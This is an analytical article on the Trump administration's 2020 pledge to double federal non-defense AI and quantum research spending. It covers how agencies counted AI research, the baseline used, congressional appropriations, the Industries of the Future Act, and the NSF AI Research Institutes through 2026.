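# "Industries of the Future" and the Trump administration's pledge to double federal AI research spending

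## The label and the first count of federal AI research, 2018 to 2019

In February 2020 President Donald Trump's White House pledged to double non-defense federal research spending on artificial intelligence (AI) and on quantum information science (QIS) by fiscal year (FY) 2022, which began on 1 October 2021. QIS uses quantum effects for computing, communication and measurement.

Both fields belonged to a group of five that the administration called "Industries of the Future". Vought and Droegemeier (2020) restated the commitment that August in a memo to the heads of federal agencies, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, and ranked the whole group as the administration's "top R&D priority". Russell Vought ran the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, and Kelvin Droegemeier ran the White House Office of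 Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which did the most to promote the label.

The pledge is hard to check because no appropriations bill has a line for federal AI research as a whole. Agencies produce the total by deciding which of their projects count as AI, and they only began doing that on a common basis in 2019, a few months before the pledge.

### OSTP and the Chief Technology Officer

In *Science & Technology Highlights in the Second Year of the Trump Administration* (2019), OSTP described its job as advising the president on how the administration can support science and technology. In practice, it writes a memo with OMB each summer listing the research priorities agencies should reflect in their budget proposals. It also coordinates agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, which gained a Select Committee on AI in May 2018, and convenes executives, university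 presidents and Nobel laureates. The US Chief Technology Officer works inside OSTP and has the same tools. Neither can appropriate money, because the Constitution leaves that to Congress.

Michael Kratsios, a former chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel, joined the White House as deputy chief technology officer in March 2017. OSTP had no confirmed director until Droegemeier took over in January 2019, so Kratsios was its de facto head for nearly two years and signed the priority memos of 2017 and 2018. The Senate confirmed him as Chief Technology Officer in August 2019. He returned in 2025 as director of OSTP.

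His first memo, *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017), asked agencies to focus on basic research in machine learning, quantum computing and other emerging technologies, but it also encouraged "budget neutral" research investments. A memo of this kind can shift money towards a favored field but cannot increase total funding. Showstack (2017), in *White House R&D priorities differ from Its budget requests*, quoted a critic who took the "budget neutral" wording as a signal of continued restraint and pointed out that the White House's 2018 request had called for deep cuts at several science agencies.

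### Where the label came from

The phrase "Industries of the Future" is older than the Trump administration. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Energy applied it in 1993 to seven energy-intensive industries, including steel, glass and petroleum refining. The first Trump White House did not adopt it immediately. The 2017 memo contained only a hope that new technologies would "create entirely new industries". A year later, Mulvaney and Kratsios (2018), in *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, listed most of the technologies later given the label (AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, advanced wireless) but still did not use the phrase.

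The earliest firmly dated White House use of "industries of the future" comes from December 2018. On December 6, the administration hosted the chief executives of Google, IBM, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Oracle. In *What should be on the agenda at White House Tech Roundtable?*, Lowenstein (2018) quoted a White House email that gave the meeting's purpose as gathering ideas to "help ensure U.S. leadership in industries of the future". The Washington Examiner's *White House strategizes with executives on US industrial leadership* called the meeting the first of several discussions on the theme. Michael Kratsios seems to have been one of the hosts, since Fortune (2018) reported that the invitation bore the names "Jared/Ivanka/Michael/Chris", presumably Jared Kushner, Ivanka Trump, Kratsios and Chris Liddell. MeriTalk reported that Kratsios named four industry areas at a Business Roundtable event,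 also on December 6: AI, quantum computing, 5G wireless and advanced manufacturing.

The phrase may appear in an earlier speech. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) also hinted at an earlier origin when it wrote that the August 2019 priorities memo "again" promoted research underpinning Industries of the Future, as if the 2018 memo had done so too. The technologies did carry over from the 2018 memo, but the name was new to the 2019 memo.

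From early 2019 the label began to appear in capitals, and Trump endorsed it. Discussing infrastructure in his State of the Union address that February, he asked Congress to invest in "the cutting edge industries of the future". Two days later the White House's *America Will Dominate the Industries of the Future* (2019) named the same four technologies as Kratsios had and did not mention biotechnology. OSTP's annual highlights, from the same month, used the phrase in lower case and only for AI and quantum information science.

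That August the label became a heading in a priorities memo. Vought and Droegemeier (2019), in *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, put AI, quantum science, computing, advanced communications, autonomous vehicles and advanced manufacturing under "American Leadership in Industries of the Future". Biotechnology went under a separate health heading. The settled list of five appeared in January 2020, when Kratsios (2020), in *Industries of the Future*, told the Senate commerce committee that the fields were:

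- artificial intelligence
- quantum information science
- 5G (advanced communications)
- biotechnology
- advanced manufacturing

He also said OSTP had recognized the importance of these industries "from the earliest days" of the administration. That may be true of the technologies, but the 2017 event he cited as the starting point was called "American Leadership in Emerging Technologies".

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts, then adopted the list. It formed a subcommittee on the subject under Darío Gil of IBM, with Kratsios as one of its subject-matter experts. PCAST's *Proposed Recommendations* (2020) opened with the same five fields. Vought and Droegemeier's August 2020 memo also listed a "future computing ecosystem" and autonomous vehicles as related technologies.

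Congress eventually asked OSTP to define "Industries of the Future". In April 2022, under President Biden, OSTP replied that the federal government had no standard definition and that people most often used the phrase for a list of emerging technologies. It offered its own list of thirteen, including battery technology, cybersecurity and plant genetics. It also proposed a working definition of the industries as advanced industrial sectors that have deep ties to research and a technical workforce, need research investment to grow, and will benefit prosperity and national security. All thirteen entries met this definition, which seems broad enough to include almost any promising technology. OSTP acknowledged that the sectors would change over time and with "analysts' judgments".

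The label's vagueness is less of a problem for tracking the money because the 2020 pledge named only two of the fields, AI and quantum science, and both had cross-agency inventories. OSTP admitted that biotechnology had no comprehensive federal inventory, so nobody could have said whether spending on it had doubled.

### From request to spending

Budget figures for a single year, such as FY2021, come in several successive versions, and mixing them causes much of the confusion over AI research funding.

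1. On 30 August 2019 OMB and OSTP sent agencies the priorities memo for FY2021. Congress had not yet approved a budget for FY2020, as GeekWire noted at the time.
2. Agencies drafted proposals, OMB revised them, and the president sent the result to Congress in February 2020. This is the *request*. It has no legal force.
3. Congress wrote its own appropriations bills, which can give an agency more or less than the president wanted. FY2021 began on 1 October 2020, and the president signed the full-year bill in late December.
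4. Agencies then estimated how much of their new money would go to particular programs. Tables usually label these estimates *enacted*.
5. After the year closed, agencies reported final figures, the *actual* amounts.

Congress appropriates money to agencies and to accounts within them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, receives a large sum for research and spreads it over thousands of grants in every science. Some of those grants are for machine learning, some are for robots that use a little of it, and some are for other subjects, such as glaciers. Congress sometimes directs that a certain amount go to AI, but most of the federal total comes from agency staff sorting projects into categories. The figure for "enacted" AI spending therefore depends partly on the law and partly on an agency's estimate of how it will use the money.

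An agency's AI total can therefore rise either because the agency funds more AI research or because it classifies more of its existing research as AI.

### Executive Order 13859 and the new category

On 11 February 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which launched what the administration called the American AI Initiative. The order provided no new money, and its closing provisions made all of it "subject to the availability of appropriations". It required heads of research agencies to "consider" AI a priority, as appropriate to their missions, and to budget an amount they decided was fitting for that priority.

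The reporting rules were stricter. After each budget request, agencies had to send OMB and OSTP their plans for AI research. Within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they had to identify the programs involved and estimate their total spending on each. Both reports had to go through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program, which already collected agencies' figures for computing research.

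The order also defined "artificial intelligence" broadly, to cover research on core techniques, prototype systems, the application and adaptation of AI techniques, supporting hardware and systems architecture, and data sets and standards. An agency that adapted an existing image classifier to count fish could report that work, as could one that invented a new learning algorithm.

NITRD sorts computing research under broad headings called program component areas, such as robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management. AI had no heading of its own, so AI projects were spread across the others. In response to the order, NITRD worked with agencies to create one. It then divided AI research into two categories for accounting. *Core AI* covers projects with a primary emphasis on AI, which agencies file under the new heading. The *AI crosscut* covers AI work within projects that have a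 different main emphasis, which stay under their old headings.

Drawing the line between them takes some judgment. Algorithms for computational linguistics and general methods for machine vision go under core AI. Research on robots goes under robotics, and its AI content counts toward the crosscut. A computer chip that imitates the brain's architecture is core AI if its designers optimized it for neural networks, but general work on such chips goes under a hardware heading. Attacks that exploit flaws in an AI system's goals are treated as an AI problem, while broader cybersecurity research has its own category.

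NITRD published the first results on 10 September 2019 in its supplement to the FY2020 budget. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019) breaks down the figures for the Energy Department's Office of Science. The office requested $71 million under the new AI heading. It also identified $38.7 million of AI work under high-capability computing infrastructure and $9.8 million under research to enable future high-capability systems, for a total of $119.5 million. The FY2020 AI request for all non-defense agencies was $973.5 million.

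Kratsios later told the Senate that this was the "first ever such reporting" of non-defense AI research. It improved transparency, but while AI had become a visible priority, the White House proposed to shrink the budget for computing research as a whole. According to the same supplement, the administration requested $5.5 billion for that research, including at defense agencies, about $195 million below the FY2019 level.

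### Adding up the FY2021 request

For the budget request that accompanied the pledge, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* listed $912 million for core AI and $590.5 million for AI work under other headings, the crosscut. The total of $1,502.5 million is the "$1.5 billion" in official summaries. Nearly two-fifths of it came from projects whose main subject was not AI. Leaving out the crosscut would miss a good deal of AI research, but comparing one year's core figure with another year's combined total would show growth of more than half even if spending had not changed.

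The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. NITRD calculated that the FY2021 request was 54.3 percent above the FY2020 request and 34.4 percent above FY2020 enacted spending. These percentages imply that enacted spending for FY2020 was roughly $1.12 billion, about $145 million more than the White House had requested. Congress probably added part of that money, since Federal Budget IQ had predicted that lawmakers would approve more spending on non-defense computing research than Trump requested. But agencies were also new to counting AI research, and the totals alone don't show how much of the difference was extra money and how much came from a more thorough search for AI projects.

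NITRD warned that its AI figures could be compared only with other AI figures from the same process, because the reporting method and the scope of "AI" were both new. In early 2019, OSTP had put NSF's investment in fundamental AI research at more than $100 million a year, which excluded the kind of applied work the executive order included. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had announced a $2 billion AI campaign in September 2018, but NITRD's count left out defense money. On the day NITRD published its first figures, Kratsios estimated in a speech that total Pentagon AI investment was nearly $1 billion, and there was no public breakdown to check this against.

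Quantum science has a separate inventory, and adding it to the AI total is reasonable. Adding further categories carries a greater risk of double counting. OSTP acknowledged in 2022 that its inventories overlap, so a single NSF microelectronics project could count in full under both computing and nanotechnology. The AI series also changed in scope when NITRD first included the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university-based centers, in its FY2022 report. The 2019 supplement gave AI figures only for the FY2020 request, not for FY2018 or FY2019, the years most needed to support a claim of rapid growth.

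## The pledge of February 2020 and the response of Congress

Trump sent Congress his FY2021 budget request on February 10, 2020, five months after NITRD published its first count of AI research. He asked for $142.2 billion for all research and development, and promised to double spending on non-defense AI research and on quantum information science by FY2022. The White House listed the main amounts in a fact sheet, *Advancing United States Leadership in the Industries of the Future*.

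For AI:

- National Science Foundation (NSF): more than $830 million, for grants and a new set of research institutes
- Energy Department's Office of Science: $125 million
- Agriculture Department: $100 million in competitive grants for advanced farm technology, "including AI"
- National Institutes of Health (NIH): $50 million for new research on chronic diseases using AI and related methods

For quantum information science:

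- NSF: more than $210 million
- Office of Science: $237 million

NSF would also get an extra $50 million for education and training in both fields. In a longer statement, the White House added that $25 million for the Office of Science would go to early research on a "quantum internet", a network of quantum computers and devices. It also highlighted $459 million for AI at DARPA and $290 million for the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, but the pledge did not cover either.

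The four civilian AI lines total about $1.1 billion of the $1.5 billion requested for non-defense AI research. The other $400 million or so was in programs that the White House did not highlight. The figures for NSF vary between documents. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, put NSF's AI request at $868 million in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2020). The White House gave "over $210 million" for NSF's quantum research in the fact sheet and $230 million in the longer statement.

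### The baseline

The White House measured the doubling from its FY2020 budget request, which was lower than what agencies were spending by the time Trump made the pledge. OSTP stated this in an August 2020 release, which AIwire reprinted as *White House Releases New Federal AI and QIS Investment Numbers* (2020). The first three columns below come from that release, and the last is twice the first.

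| | FY2020 request (official baseline) | FY2020 enacted (estimate) | FY2021 request | Target for FY2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $973.5 million | $1,118 million | $1,503 million | $1,947 million |
| Quantum | $435 million | $579 million | $699 million | $870 million |

In February, officials had given rounder targets. Axios' *Trump wants to double quantum, AI R&D budgets* reported $2 billion for AI and $860 million for quantum science, which implies a quantum baseline of $430 million. That baseline included money from the Defense Department as well as from Energy, NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OSTP called both totals "nondefense", but this was accurate only for AI.

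The choice of baseline made the pledge much easier to keep. Reaching $1.95 billion for AI would have required an increase of about 74 percent over FY2020 enacted spending, and the target for quantum science was only about 50 percent above the enacted figure. The low baseline also made the increases in the FY2021 request look larger, more so for quantum science than for AI. The quantum request was 61 percent above the official baseline but only 21 percent above enacted spending.

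Congress had already funded more than half of the quantum increase that the White House announced in February when it passed the FY2020 appropriations in December 2019. Some of the gap between the announced and actual increases may exist because the enacted estimate covered more agencies than the request did. The Office of Science is a clear example of the overlap. The White House described its $237 million for quantum research as an increase of nearly $70 million, but AIP reported that Congress had already given the office $195 million for FY2020. The proposed increase over existing funding was therefore $42 million.

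The administration had a practical reason to use the request as its baseline in February, because nobody had yet added up the enacted figures. Kratsios told reporters that the count would take until summer because it was "extraordinarily complicated and taxing on the agencies to pull together", according to Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022*. That reason no longer applied by August, when OSTP published the enacted estimates but kept the lower baseline.

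That month, OSTP also claimed on the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Information Science Research and Development Summary* that the administration was "well on its way" to doubling. Its only FY2021 numbers were the president's proposals, which Congress had not yet acted on.

### A 6 percent rise or a 9 percent cut

The White House also announced a 6 percent increase for federal research as a whole, again measured from its FY2020 request. The Congressional Research Service compared the FY2021 request with the $156 billion Congress had enacted for FY2020 and found a cut of $13.8 billion, or 8.8 percent. After inflation, the cut was 10.6 percent.

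Both calculations are correct, but only the second compares the proposal with money that agencies actually had. The 6 percent figure is measured against a request that Congress had ignored. Droegemeier, the OSTP director, insisted on that figure in a call with reporters, according to *Trump's new budget cuts all but a favored few science programs*, a news article carried by the advocacy group Research!America.

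The cuts fell on the agencies that were supposed to carry out the AI and quantum plans. NSF would lose 6.5 percent of its budget, NIH about 7 percent and the Office of Science nearly 17 percent. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computer science departments and industrial laboratories, put the cut to NIST at 19 percent. Federal spending on basic research would fall by $2.8 billion. The Department of Veterans Affairs was the only major agency whose research budget would grow.

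NSF's non-AI programs would have lost more than the roughly $540 million cut to the agency as a whole. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the agency's $868 million for AI was a 76 percent increase, which implies that NSF was spending roughly $490 million on AI in FY2020. If that baseline is right, AI would have gained about $375 million and everything else NSF pays for would have lost around $900 million, unless the agency met part of the AI target by relabeling grants it already funded.

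### The arguments over the request

In its defense, the administration argued that a government should choose its priorities. Droegemeier spoke of "placing our money on things that are extremely important" and suggested that private industry and universities could spend more on fields the agencies ranked lower. When a reporter asked about climate research, one of the fields facing cuts, he said he wanted to keep the discussion on AI and quantum science.

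Officials also pointed to foreign rivals. "If we don't, others will do it," said Paul Dabbar, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science. In August, Kratsios justified the emphasis on the two fields by citing "strong global competition". Stephen Ezell, a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar argument in ITIF's statement (2020). He called AI and quantum computing "foundational technologies" for competitiveness and national security, and warned that competitors "from Europe to Asia" were trying to take the lead from the United States. Ezell did not mention the cuts, and his argument for spending more on AI gives no reason to fund it by spending less on materials science or biology.

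CRA stood to gain more than most from the pledge, since its members do much of the country's AI research. It praised the increases but called the request as a whole "not supportable" in *President's Budget Proposes Big Cuts to R&D, but Big Boost to AI/Quantum*. Its main argument was that AI and quantum science depend on other fields. Quantum devices need advances in materials science, and work on the ethics of AI and its effects on jobs needs social scientists. Broad research funding also pays to train the people whom the favored fields later hire. Since nobody can predict where the next breakthrough will come from, CRA thought it risky to concentrate funding on a few subjects.

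Other groups objected to the total. Peter McPherson, president of the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, said it fell "far short of the investment needed" to keep the country's economic position. Mary Woolley of Research!America called the budget a "devastating blow" to patients. According to the article, NIH would award 1,874 fewer new and competing grants than the 11,379 expected that year.

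CRA seems to have had the stronger argument. Droegemeier's suggestion that private money could fill the gaps is weakest for basic research, because companies can't capture most of the benefits and tend to underinvest in it. In 2018, the federal government funded 42 percent of American basic research and business funded 29 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI was also a much better candidate for industry funding than polar science.

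A third group thought the pledge was too small. Two months before Trump made it, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, had called in a 2019 report for $25 billion a year in federal AI research spending by FY2025. That is about thirteen times the administration's target for FY2022. Representatives of Intel, Nvidia and the engineering society IEEE had also said the country needed to invest more than the first $1 billion request, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*.

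The advisory council in that headline was PCAST, the president's own panel of outside experts. On June 30, 2020 it approved recommendations that went well beyond the pledge. It wanted federal AI funding to reach $10 billion by 2030, about five times the target for FY2022. Schwarber (2020), in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur 'Industries of the Future'*, summarized the more specific proposals:

- $1 billion over five years for at least one AI institute in every state, which works out at about $4 million a year for each
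- $500 million over five years for national quantum computing facilities that outside researchers could use
- up to $50 million for local boards that would help people retrain for technical jobs
- new "Industries of the Future Institutes", each with several hundred to a few thousand researchers from government, companies and universities

The Energy Department would run the last of these, starting with one institute for AI in manufacturing and one for AI in biotechnology. PCAST expected American companies to be spending more than $100 billion a year on AI research within five years, so even the larger federal program it proposed would have been small by comparison. Droegemeier promised the council that its report would not "sit on a shelf". But PCAST only advises the president, and a program of this size needed money from Congress.

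### What Congress appropriated

Congress rejected Trump's proposed research cuts, as it had in each of the previous three years. But it had little room to increase spending, because a July 2019 budget deal allowed domestic discretionary spending to rise by only $2.5 billion, or 0.4 percent, in FY2021. Both chambers passed the final bill on December 21, 2020, and Trump signed it on December 27.

| | FY2021 request | FY2021 final |
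|---|---|---|
| NSF, total | $7.74 billion | $8.49 billion |
| NSF, AI | $868 million | up to $868 million |
| NSF, quantum | $226 million | up to $226 million |
| Office of Science, total | $5.84 billion | $7.03 billion |
| Office of Science, AI | $125 million | at least $100 million |
| Office of Science, quantum | $237 million | at least $245 million |

Lawmakers accepted most of the AI and quantum increases and rejected the cuts that went with them. The AI and quantum amounts come from directions that accompanied the bill, which set minimums for the Office of Science. *Final FY21 Appropriations* (Peterson, 2021) reported that the office had to raise its AI spending from $71 million to at least $100 million, $25 million less than Trump had asked for. The minimum for quantum research was $8 million more than he had asked for, and half of that money was for five research centers that the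 department had set up in 2020.

Congress matched the request for both fields at NSF, as Schwarber (2021) explained in an article on the agency's final appropriation, but it set the amounts as maximums. The phrase "up to $868 million" permits NSF to spend that much on AI without requiring it. Congress also told NSF to give at least level support to "core research" and to keep funding for the social sciences from falling, which answered part of CRA's complaint. NSF's total budget rose by $208 million, but raising AI spending from about $490 million to the maximum would take more than $350 million, and the quantum increase would require still more. NSF could reach these levels only by moving money out of other work or by counting more of its existing grants as AI.

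Under NSF's spending plan, its computing directorate was due to receive $1,022 million, $40 million less than Trump had requested. Every other research directorate was due to receive more than he had requested. Biology, for example, was $114 million above the request and engineering $126 million. This suggests that AI funding fell short but doesn't prove it, since NSF also funds AI research outside the computing directorate. The money that Congress added to the request went to the fields Trump had wanted to cut.

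NIST's research budget rose 5 percent to $788 million, with much of the increase going to quantum science and AI (Schwarber, 2021). Congress paid for this by cutting NIST's construction and maintenance budget by a third, so the agency's total budget stayed flat at $1.03 billion, according to CRA (2020).

Whether the government-wide total for AI reached the $1.5 billion in the request depended on how agencies divided and counted their money afterwards.

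### The Industries of the Future Act

Congress also wrote the doubling goal into law. In January 2020, a few weeks before Trump's pledge, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Industries of the Future Act. His co-sponsors were the Republican Cory Gardner and the Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Gary Peters, according to the committee's *Committee Leaders Introduce Industries of the Future Bill*. Kratsios praised the bill in testimony before the committee that month.

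The Senate later attached the proposal to its version of the annual defense authorization act, and it stayed in the final bill as section 9412, which used the administration's favored label, "Industries of the Future." Trump vetoed the bill on December 23. Both chambers overrode the veto with two-thirds majorities, and the act became law on January 1, 2021 (Thomas, 2021, *FY21 NDAA Enacted*).

The text, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces as the *Industries of the Future Act of 2020*, gave the OSTP director 120 days to send Congress a report containing:

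1. a definition of "industries of the future"
2. an assessment of the "current baseline" of civilian federal research spending on them
3. a plan to double the baseline for AI and quantum science by FY2022
4. a detailed plan to raise spending on all the industries together to $10 billion a year by FY2025
5. a plan to draw in matching investment from companies and others
6. proposals for carrying all this out, including draft legislation if needed

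The act also created a coordination council of federal officials to advise OSTP. The council was to expire after six years, on January 1, 2027.

The word "current" could have made the goal harder to reach. Its plain meaning is what the government was spending when the law passed, whereas the White House had measured its pledge from an older, lower request. Doubling even the FY2020 enacted estimate for AI would have required more than $2.2 billion by FY2022, about $290 million above the White House target. OSTP instead kept the previous administration's baseline of $973.5 million in its *Interim Progress Report on the Industries of the Future Act of 2020* (2021).

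The $10 billion goal was even vaguer. The Trump administration had used the label "Industries of the Future" for five fields, but the act left OSTP to decide which industries counted. Biotechnology, one of the five, had no comprehensive federal inventory, so nobody could tell how large an increase Congress was asking for.

Section 9412 gave no agency any money because it was part of an authorization act. Such an act sets policy, creates programs, and may state how much Congress can later spend on them, but agencies can commit money only once an appropriations act provides it. In the same defense act, Congress told NSF to support a network of AI institutes, but "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose", as the provision now reads in the U.S. Code. Section 9412 was weaker because it only required OSTP to write a plan.

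Even when an authorization specifies a dollar amount, appropriators may not provide it. The Energy Act that Congress passed in December 2020 called for an immediate increase in fusion research funding to $996 million, as Peterson noted, but appropriators provided $672 million, about the same as the year before.

Section 9412 also became law too late to affect the FY2021 appropriations, which Trump had signed five days earlier. OSTP's plan for doubling AI and quantum research by FY2022 was due at the start of May 2021, five months before that fiscal year began. By then a new president, who had made no such pledge, was preparing the budget.

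## The National AI Research Institutes, 2019 to 2026

Part of the AI plan was already under way when Trump made his pledge. In October 2019, NSF had asked universities to propose National AI Research Institutes. Proposals were due on January 28, 2020, two weeks before he sent Congress the FY2021 request.

An institute is a team, usually spread over several universities, that works on one broad subject with one large grant. By 2025 the network had grown to 29 institutes.

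### What NSF asked for

In its first call for proposals, NSF (2019) wanted teams to take on larger and longer-term problems than typical research grants support. Each institute had to train students and do both foundational research, which develops AI methods independent of any application, and "use-inspired" research, which looks for new methods while working on a practical problem. NSF avoided the word "applied" because it did not want to fund work that only applied known techniques.

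Proposals had to fit one of six themes. NSF and its partners ended up with one institute for each theme except agriculture, which got two:

- trustworthy AI: University of Oklahoma, for weather, climate and coastal oceanography
- foundations of machine learning: University of Texas at Austin
- agriculture and food: two institutes that the Agriculture Department funded
- AI-augmented learning: University of Colorado Boulder
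- molecular synthesis and manufacturing: University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign
- physics: Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)

Each award would provide $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, or up to $4 million a year, according to Oregon State University's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019). NSF planned to make one to six of these awards, plus about eight small planning grants, for a total of $24 million to $124 million. That range fits one to six institutes at $20 million each, plus $4 million for planning grants. Campus Technology's *NSF Creates AI-Powered Innovation Program* (2019) reported a total of about $120 million.

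The departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs joined NSF in the first call. Only universities and nonprofit organizations could apply. NSF also barred applicants from offering to share the cost, so a rich university could not improve its chances that way.

Companies joined the program with the second call for proposals, in August 2020. Amazon, Intel, Google and Accenture signed on as partners and the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped out, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists. Companies can also work with a single institute. The partners of AI-ALOE, an adult education institute led by Georgia Tech, include Intel, the audio company Dolby and a bolt manufacturer.

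Panels of outside researchers review the proposals. For the second competition, NSF recruited volunteers through notices such as eCALS's *Reviewers sought for NSF National AI Research Institute competition* (2020). NSF organized the panels by theme to limit conflicts of interest, and people who had submitted a proposal could still serve. In the third call, NSF began requiring short preliminary proposals because most teams were writing long applications for a competition with very few winners.

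### One institute: AI and physics at MIT

The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) started in 2020 with about $4 million a year and researchers from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts. Its researchers study whether machine learning can lead to new ways of doing physics, and whether ideas from physics can improve machine learning.

Its work on quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons, is an example of both. Physicists use lattice quantum chromodynamics to calculate how these particles interact, representing space and time as a grid of points. The calculation needs a huge number of random samples of what the fields on the grid might look like, and standard methods can be slow to produce them. IAIFI's researchers propose the samples with generative models, similar to those that produce images. They also build the symmetries of physics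 and guarantees of exactness into their methods, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*. With such a guarantee, a poorly trained model slows the calculation but does not bias the answer.

Other members of the institute use AI to process collision data from the Large Hadron Collider in real time and to make the LIGO gravitational-wave experiment more sensitive.

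IAIFI reports that its first phase produced more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 200 software packages. Eight postdoctoral fellows have finished its training program, and three have found faculty positions. The institute received nearly 600 applications for about 100 places in its 2026 summer school.

Other institutes report similar tallies. Tang (2026) reported in *NSF Awards $20M to USC and Collaborators to Renew AI Institute* that AI4OPT, a Georgia Tech-led institute for mathematical optimization, produced more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers. AI-ALOE reached more than 50,000 learners. NSF credits the Texas institute's work on diffusion models with powering the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which is probably the clearest case of an institute's research reaching widely used products.

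All of these figures come from the institutes, their universities or NSF. They show that the institutes were productive, but not whether an institute produced more than a few dozen ordinary grants would have with the same $20 million, which is the comparison that matters for the program's design.

### The award rounds

| Round | Awards | Announced total | Main partners | Institutes founded so far |
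|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | more than $100 million | Agriculture Department | 7 |
| 2021 | 11 | $220 million | federal agencies; Amazon, Google, Intel, Accenture | 18 |
| 2023 | 7 | $140 million | other federal agencies | 25 |
| 2024 | 2 | up to $40 million | Simons Foundation | 27 |
| 2025 | 5, plus a hub | $100 million | Capital One, Intel | 29 |

The 2020 total comes from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a member of the Oklahoma team, which put NSF's investment at more than $100 million for seven institutes. Seven awards of $20 million would cost $140 million, so the figure may cover only the five institutes that NSF itself paid for.

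The 2021 round was the largest by these totals. UC San Diego's *NSF makes $20 Million investment in Optimization-focused AI Research Institute* reports $20 million over five years for each of the eleven winners. OSTP's count of 18 institutes in April 2022 matches the first two rounds combined. In 2023 NSF added seven more, this time emphasizing ethical and trustworthy AI.

The 2024 round produced two institutes for astronomy. In the call for proposals, NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, each offered up to $20 million, so half of the advertised money was not federal. The money was to be split evenly between two awards of about $4 million a year.

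In July 2025 NSF, with Capital One and Intel, announced $100 million for five institutes and a hub at the University of California, Davis, that connects the whole network. Three of the five awards renewed institutes from 2020, in Texas, Colorado and Illinois. The two new institutes were Cornell's for materials and Brown's for AI assistants. *NSF Announces $100M for AI Research Institutes* (Griffin, 2026), an article on a grant-writing company's blog, incorrectly described all five institutes as new and the announcement as the program's largest expansion since its launch.

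### From announced totals to yearly spending

The announced totals sound large partly because each covers several years. The 2021 round works out as follows:

- $220 million ÷ 11 institutes = $20 million each
- $20 million ÷ 5 years = $4 million a year for each institute
- $4 million × 11 institutes = $44 million a year for the whole round

The $4 million is split among several campuses. The University of Southern California will receive $5.6 million of AI4OPT's renewed five-year award, or about $1.1 million a year for a team of five researchers and their students.

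NITRD published the institutes' yearly federal budgets separately from its main AI figures. The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The last column gives the institutes' share of NITRD's total for all AI research, leaving out supplemental funding.

| Fiscal year | All agencies | NSF | Agriculture | Share of AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 actual | 77.9 | 53.9 | 20.0 | 2.7% |
| 2023 actual | 118.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 | 3.8% |
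| 2024 enacted | 69.0 | 52.3 | 8.0 | 2.3% |
| 2025 request | 72.3 | 61.9 | 4.0 | 2.2% |

At $4 million each, 18 institutes would cost $72 million a year and 25 would cost $100 million, which roughly matches the figures for FY2022 and FY2023. Funding fell 42 percent in FY2024, and two-thirds of the drop came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $8 million. This suggests the department pays for its awards largely up front, in which case the institutes' own spending would have been much steadier than the figures in the table.

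NSF's contribution also fell, by $12 million, to well below the $74 million the Biden administration had requested for FY2024. The administration's request for all agencies was $110.1 million that year and fell to $72.3 million the next.

The percentages understate the institutes' share of civilian research. NITRD calls its AI totals "nondefense", but the agencies listed on the same pages include the Missile Defense Agency and the Space Force. The institutes' budgets also contain a little defense money, $7.2 million in FY2023.

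The institutes are a small program. They receive less than a tenth of the more than $700 million a year that NSF says it invests in AI. They also could not have done much to fulfill the 2020 pledge, which required about $974 million a year on top of the official baseline. Even in FY2023, the most expensive year in the table, they cost about an eighth of that.

### Renewals and an expiry

The first awards came with no promise of a second phase, but NSF later let institutes compete for one and has renewed four of the five it funded in 2020. It renewed three in July 2025 and the fourth, IAIFI, in June 2026. IAIFI's funding rose from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, which roughly matches the rise in consumer prices since 2020.

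At least three institutes from the 2021 round have also secured funding until 2031. AI4OPT received $20 million and held a retreat in mid-November 2026 to plan its new phase. The Institute in Dynamic Systems, which the University of Washington leads, received the same amount (University of Hawaiʻi News, *$20M grant renews UH role in AI research to improve engineering design*, 2026). AI-ALOE received $18.4 million (Johnson, *$18.4M NSF Renewal Expands AI-ALOE's Mission*, 2026). After inflation, all three have less to spend than in their first five years.

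The exception from 2020 is Oklahoma's weather institute, AI2ES. Its director, Amy McGovern, learned by email in June 2025 that NSF would not renew the award, according to an NPR story on KALW (2025). The institute had received $20 million and expected another $20 million. McGovern said one of its projects, which helps with sea-turtle rescues, saves hundreds of thousands of dollars by shortening the closure of a bay.

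McGovern told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES", since seven universities would have no reason to keep working together. At one of them, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the grant had supported about 50 students. In FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*, an NSF spokesperson praised the early institutes and said further awards remained possible, "subject to appropriations", but gave no reason for the refusal. The administration was cutting NSF grants at the time and had proposed to eliminate the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, so an institute with "climate" in its name was vulnerable. But institutes also compete for renewal, and AI2ES may simply have lost. NSF gave it one more year to spend the rest of the original grant.

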